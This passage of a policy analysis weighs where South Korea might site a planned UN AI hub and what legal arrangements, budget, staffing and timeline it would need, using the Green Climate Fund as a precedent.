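| Gwangju (proposal) | No | Institute suggests offering land | Muan airport needs to resume normal service | Proposes attracting the UN computing centre | National AI data centre |

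The table has no column for money or local rules because there is so little to report. None of the contenders appears to have announced how much it would spend on the hub each year. Goyang planned to work out financial support and change its ordinances, and the Gwangju Institute recommended help with land and running costs. A city can offer cheap rent through an ordinance but can't give an agency immunity from Korean courts, so the most important legal terms will be the same wherever the hub goes.

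### Should the hub go to the capital region?

About half the country's people live in the capital region (Seoul, Incheon and Gyeonggi Province), which covers about an eighth of its land. Governments have tried for decades to spread jobs and public institutions more evenly, and President Lee has continued the effort. Jung (2026) reports in *Governor Wi Seong-gon Proposes 40MW Data Center to Government* that Lee discussed balanced development with provincial governors and mayors on 26 August.

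The government's AI programmes follow this policy. 이 reported that all seven Asia-Pacific AI districts are outside the capital region and build on regional AI centres that the government has developed since 2020. By that logic, the hub should go to a city such as Busan or Gwangju.

International offices have instead gone to the capital region. The development banks' centres are in Songdo or planned for Seoul, and a hub in the region would be close to them.

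Incheon's airport gives the city a large advantage if the hub mainly runs courses and meetings, but a fairly small one if residents do most of its work. If 20 health officials flew in from Dhaka for a five-day course, they could get from the airport to Songdo within an hour. Getting to Busan could take another three or four hours each way, so they would lose most of a working day to the extra travel. An engineer living in Korea for three years would hardly notice the difference.

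Supporters of the other regions rightly say that the hub's tools need testing in varied places. Songdo is a wealthy planned district, and a tool that works there may fail in a village with an ageing population and one clinic. This is a reason to involve several regions in the hub's projects wherever the campus is, since an agency can run a trial in a village without moving its offices there.

This suggests a compromise, with one campus and trials around the country. In March, Breeze in Busan had raised the possibility of spreading the hub's functions over several sites. That would please more local governments, but each office would need its own managers and security, and the agencies would lose much of the benefit of having their engineers together. Trial sites without permanent UN staff would be cheaper and still give other regions a share of the work.

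On the public evidence, Incheon has the strongest case if the priority is to open in 2027 with as little disruption as possible. Busan has the strongest case outside the capital region, because it has said where staff would work and when. The choice between them could easily depend on whether the criteria give extra points for existing international organizations, which would favour Incheon, or for regional balance, which would favour Busan. The leaders of Incheon, Busan and South Chungcheong all belong to the president's Democratic Party, so party politics gives no obvious reason to choose one over another.

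### What the agencies and their staff want

None of the nine agencies appears to have publicly backed a Korean city. UNICEF has said that it wants a formal staff presence in the hub, but has not said where the hub should be. The organizations in Songdo agreed in July to work more closely with Incheon, but organizations that the city already hosts would be expected to agree to this, and they do not speak for the nine agencies.

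The only public claim about staff preferences comes from Korean officials, who told Asia Business Daily that Americans and Europeans would rather work in Western countries. If they are right, Korea will have some trouble attracting people to any of these cities. The claim doesn't show that someone reluctant to leave Geneva would prefer Songdo to Busan, though schools, flights and work for a spouse would probably matter to them.

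The government and the UN have been negotiating the mix of Korean and international staff, and a larger Korean share could strengthen the case for the capital region. Korean AI engineers often already live and work around Seoul, and might turn down a job that meant moving their families across the country. International staff will have to move wherever the hub is, and may be open to Busan if the schools are good.

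The ministry could ask the agencies what they need before it publishes the criteria. It has good reason to, because nothing the agencies have signed so far obliges them to send anyone to the winning city.

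## The law, money and staff needed before the hub can open

The government still aims to open the hub in 2027. By early December 2026, nine UN agencies and five development banks had publicly supported the project, and parliament had just passed a budget that was meant to include money for it. The partners had agreed on the hub's broad functions and on working groups to plan it. They had not announced who would direct it, how many people would work there or how they would share the cost.

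The status of the legal talks is less clear. Breeze in Busan reported that nobody had announced a host country agreement as of late March. UNICEF said in April that it was working toward one. On 7 October Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who signed the letter of intent, told 24 foreign ambassadors that South Korea would establish the hub. ZDNet Korea reported that the government was trying to set up an office in the country, but did not mention a signed agreement.

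Lawyers usually negotiate such texts in private, so drafts may well exist. But the government publicized even a vague letter in March, so it would probably have announced a binding agreement with an agency such as WHO.

### A new organization, a joint office or a cluster

ZDNet Korea described the hub as going beyond the form of a single international organization. Several arrangements would fit that description, and the choice among them affects almost everything else.

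The most ambitious option would be to create a new international organization, which can take years. South Korea already hosts two. UNDP began the project that became the International Vaccine Institute and picked South Korea as its host in 1994. Governments signed the founding agreement in 1996, and the institute moved into its permanent building in Seoul in 2003. The Global Green Growth Institute, which advises governments on environmental policy, was quicker. It began as a Korean foundation in 2010 and became a treaty organization two years later.

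A joint office under one agency would be simpler. The UN International Computing Centre serves dozens of UN bodies this way, under WHO's legal status. Each agency could instead open its own office in a shared building, as about ten UN bodies have done at UN City in Copenhagen.

| | New organization | Joint office under one agency | Cluster of agency offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunities | Needs its own agreement from the start | The lead agency's immunities cover the office | Each agency relies on its own |
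| Procurement | Writes its own rules | Follows the lead agency's rules | Several sets of rules, though agencies can often use one another's contracts |
| Data | Agencies must hand data to a separate body | The lead agency's policy governs shared data | Each agency keeps its data; sharing needs further agreements |
| Control | A board, probably with a Korean seat | The lead agency appoints the director | Each office answers to its own headquarters |

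South Korea has joined the UN's two main treaties on immunity, one for the UN itself and one for the specialized agencies. The first would give UNICEF or UNDP staff in Korea basic protection without a new agreement. The second covers only the specialized agencies to which Korea has extended it. IOM belongs to neither group, and its constitution leaves immunities to agreements with individual governments. A host country agreement would also cover practical matters such as visas, tax on imported equipment, work permits for spouses and the cost of repairs.

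The treaties make an organization's archives inviolable, so the host's police and courts cannot search or seize them. This protection clearly covers files in an agency's own office. It is less clear whether it covers a shared dataset on a server that belongs to a Korean ministry or company, so the agencies' lawyers will probably want the agreement to cover such servers explicitly. Korean engineers working on the campus for their own employers would normally have no immunity.

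A cluster with a small coordinating office seems the most likely outcome. UNICEF wants its own staff presence and its own agreement, and the UN's reform plans favour joint hubs that create no new institution. A cluster can also start with two or three agencies and let others join later. Its weakness is that it would have no director to decide between agencies if, for example, UNHCR and WFP wanted the same engineers at the same time. To address this, one agency could employ the shared engineers while a committee of all the participants sets priorities.

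### How long the Green Climate Fund took

The Green Climate Fund is the best Korean precedent because its dates are clear. Governments agreed in December 2010 to create the fund. Germany, Mexico, Namibia, Poland, South Korea and Switzerland applied to host it by the April 2012 deadline. The fund's board chose Songdo that October, and the annual UN climate conference endorsed the choice in December.

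The last column of the table applies the same intervals to the hub, assuming the science ministry chooses a city in mid-February 2027, about when Incheon expects a decision.

| Step | Green Climate Fund | Time since the choice of Songdo | Same pace for the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of site | 20 October 2012 | | Mid-February 2027 |
| Headquarters agreement signed | 10 June 2013 | Under 8 months | Early October 2027 |
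| Agreement takes effect, after parliament's consent | 27 August 2013 | 10 months | Late December 2027 |
| Secretariat opens | 4 December 2013 | 13 and a half months | Late March 2028 |

At that pace the hub would miss its target by about three months, a short delay for a project of this kind. The Green Climate Fund also moved fairly fast, with an interim secretariat to do the preparatory work and space in a tower that Incheon was already building.

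South Korea offered the Green Climate Fund rent-free offices, $1 million a year toward running costs until 2019, and $40 million to build up developing countries' capacity. It later pledged far more to the fund itself, with $100 million in 2014, $200 million in 2019 and $300 million in 2023. Hosting was not the only reason for these pledges, since many countries contribute without hosting. But a host that contributes little looks bad, so the finance ministry should expect similar pressure over the hub.

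The Green Climate Fund's staff in Songdo grew much more slowly than the public had been led to expect. In 2012 Korean officials and newspapers talked of about 500 resident employees, and the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, estimated the economic benefit at about 380 billion won a year. The fund opened with a few dozen people and had roughly 250 by the end of the decade. It still does useful work in Songdo, but a city that had planned shops and schools for 500 families would have overestimated demand.

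The fund is an imperfect comparison for the hub. It was a single organization whose board could approve one agreement. The hub may need up to nine agreements, and an agency that has to consult its governing body may wait months for the next meeting. The fund also hired staff with its own money, while the hub depends on agencies that are cutting posts.

The fund could not start serious talks with South Korea until it had chosen a country, but the agencies have been talking to the South Korean government since at least March 2026. Most of an agreement on immunities and visas would be the same whether the hub was in Busan or Incheon. Several agencies also have offices in South Korea. If its existing agreement allows, UNDP, for instance, could add two or three AI specialists to its policy centre in Seoul and move them to the hub later. That could save most of a year.

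### The hub in the 2027 budget

In May, officials told Asia Business Daily that they were discussing whether to put the hub's costs in the 2027 budget proposal. The science ministry's proposal of 1 September included the hub under "AI inclusive society", a 1.17 trillion won heading which also funds more AI-focused universities and new graduate schools, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The article gives no separate figure for the hub. Detailed budget papers normally list each project, so a figure probably exists, but it was evidently too small or too uncertain to include in the announcement.

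The National Assembly passed the national budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The main dispute was over a new "future response fund". The parties agreed to create it but cut its planned spending by 6.4 trillion won. The science ministry will receive 29.73 trillion won, 81.5 billion won more than the government had proposed (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*).

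김 (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* that the ministry's total for AI stayed at the proposed 9.4 trillion won. The hub therefore probably kept its money, but this is weak evidence. The total is rounded to the nearest 100 billion won, and the hub's entire share could be smaller than that, so Parliament could have doubled or removed the hub's money without changing the published total.

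### What the hub might cost

An international specialist often costs a UN agency $200,000 to $300,000 a year, including pension, housing support and school fees. At $250,000 each, 100 such posts would cost roughly $25 million a year, or about 38 billion won. Agencies also charge donors for overheads, commonly 6 to 13 per cent. The total would be between 3 and 4 per cent of the "AI inclusive society" heading.

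Computing would probably cost less than staff. The free "AI for Everyone" service has 250 billion won for 2027, which a ministry official said would cover the rent of about 2,000 advanced GPUs, enough for 10 million users a day. Even if all the money went on rent, each GPU would cost 125 million won a year, so 100 GPUs for the hub would cost at most 12.5 billion won a year.

Getting access to the chips may be harder than paying for them. The ministry plans to spend 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 next-generation GPUs, but it wants them for a Korean model that can compete with the world's best. A national AI computing centre is not due to be finished until 2028. If the hub opens in 2027, its engineers will have to rent capacity or borrow it from a project whose leaders think they have too few chips.

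How long the funding lasts matters more to an agency than the amount. An engineer is unlikely to move a family from Geneva for a post that the National Assembly might stop funding after a year. The constitution lets the Assembly approve several years of spending in advance, and the government could also pay into a trust fund at the start, as it is doing for the Asian Development Bank's centre. Neither the budget proposal, as 서 described it, nor the reports on the final budget mention a commitment to the hub beyond 2027.

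It is also unclear whether anyone except South Korea will pay for the hub. The development banks' money is for their own centres. The agencies may contribute some staff time, but officials in Seoul should probably assume that South Korea will pay for nearly everything in the first few years.

### Seconded staff and the Korean share

The government and the UN do not seem to have announced any result from their talks on staff numbers and the Korean share. The staff could be small at first, with 27 people if each of the nine agencies sent three.

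A seconded employee works in one organization while remaining on the staff of another. For the hub, this could mean a WHO epidemiologist posted to Korea or a Korean ministry official on loan to WHO. The two would have different loyalties. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and the specialized agencies have similar rules. A Korean official on loan would have to follow them too, while knowing that the ministry would decide their next promotion.

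Korean staff need no relocation package and can deal with local hospitals and companies in Korean, and the country has plenty of AI engineers. Hiring many Koreans would also create jobs that politicians could cite as a benefit. But if 80 per cent of the staff were Korean, other governments might see the hub as a Korean institute with a few UN visitors. They would then have less reason to trust it with their data or follow its guidelines.

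The share matters most in the senior posts. Most of the programmers could be Korean with little harm, provided the people who choose projects and approve test results worked for the agencies. South Korea could reasonably ask for a deputy director and a seat on a steering committee. It should not ask for control over which tools pass their tests, because many Korean companies hope to sell them.

### Who is in charge now

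Han Seong-sook replaced Kim Min-seok as prime minister on 1 July. Han used to run Naver, a large Korean internet company that builds its own AI models, and so knows the industry better than most politicians. Han should have inherited the chair of the hosting committee, if the committee continues in the same form.

The science ministry has become the most visible leader of the project. Ryu and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promoted the hub in October, and the ministry holds the hub's budget and is choosing its site. Ryu has been involved since at least the signing in Geneva, which gives the agencies some continuity. But the ministry cannot complete the project without the foreign and finance ministries.

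The science ministry needs an opening it can announce, while the finance ministry will want to limit open-ended costs. But when an agency's lawyer asks whether Korea will pay for ten posts until 2032, all three ministries need to give the same answer. In March 2026 the prime minister dealt with such problems by leading the talks personally. If Han does not have the time, the obvious substitute would be a full-time chief negotiator with authority over the three ministries.

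### Criticism of the cost and the return

Most public criticism concerns the AI budget as a whole, and some of it applies to the hub. Kim Dong-hwan, the head of 42Maru, told 김 in December that the government should judge AI spending by how many companies grew and how much economic value they created, rather than by how much it spends.

The hub would do badly by this standard even if it succeeded. A tool that helps clinics in Malawi find tuberculosis earlier might save many lives but bring a Korean company only one modest contract. Judging the hub as foreign aid would be fairer, by asking whether the same money would have done more good through WHO's ordinary programmes. The government does not seem to have tried to apply this test, which is also a hard one.

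The official case for the hub depends on the audience. At home, supporters such as Cha Ji-ho have stressed the business opportunities, while Ryu told the ambassadors in October that the whole world should share AI's benefits and deal with its risks together. The two arguments are compatible, but the first makes the second less convincing abroad.

Critics also worry about who gets the computing power. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to publish its GPU allocation rules early and reserve some GPUs for small companies and university laboratories. Ko was not talking about the hub, but UN teams would compete for the same GPUs. The hub's allocation would be easier to defend if the government published it along with everyone else's.

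The government is weakest on transparency. Officials say Korea offered less than its rivals but have given no figures, so Koreans cannot tell whether the deal is good value. Secrecy may be justified while talks continue, since an agency that learned what another had been promised would ask for the same. That justification will largely disappear once the agreements are signed. If parliament has to approve them, their legal terms will become public anyway.

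The Global Green Growth Institute shows the risk of loose spending rules at a new body. In 2013 Danish newspapers reported that the institute had paid for its chairman, the former Danish prime minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen, to fly first class. Denmark's development minister resigned that November after giving parliament wrong information about the institute's travel rules. A cluster of UN offices would carry less of this risk because each agency already has auditors and travel rules, but any new coordinating office would need its own from the first day.

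### How soon is "soon"?

In October, Bae said the hub would launch "soon". The Korean word he used for "launch", *chulbeom*, refers to the formal start of a government or an organization, and does not imply that the hub will be fully staffed by then.

If Bae meant a formal start with a small office and a few staff, the hub could open in 2027. The government controls most of what that requires, since it has a budget and can rent rooms in whichever city wins. Agencies that already work in Korea can send people to an opening. The office that the government was trying to set up in October may be meant for this.

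A working campus is much further away. The ministry first has to choose a city, and each agency has to decide what it will send and under which legal terms. Korea has to commit funding for more than a year, and parliament may have to approve one or more agreements. Then the agencies have to recruit, which commonly takes six months or more for an international post. Some of these steps can overlap, but an agency that signed in October 2027 would probably not have its team in place before spring 2028.

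The government could start real work in 2027 by focusing on one or two agencies instead of waiting for all nine. UNICEF and WHO are the obvious candidates because UNICEF already wants an agreement and WHO has a specific programme in mind. An agreement with either would also give the other agencies' lawyers a text to copy.
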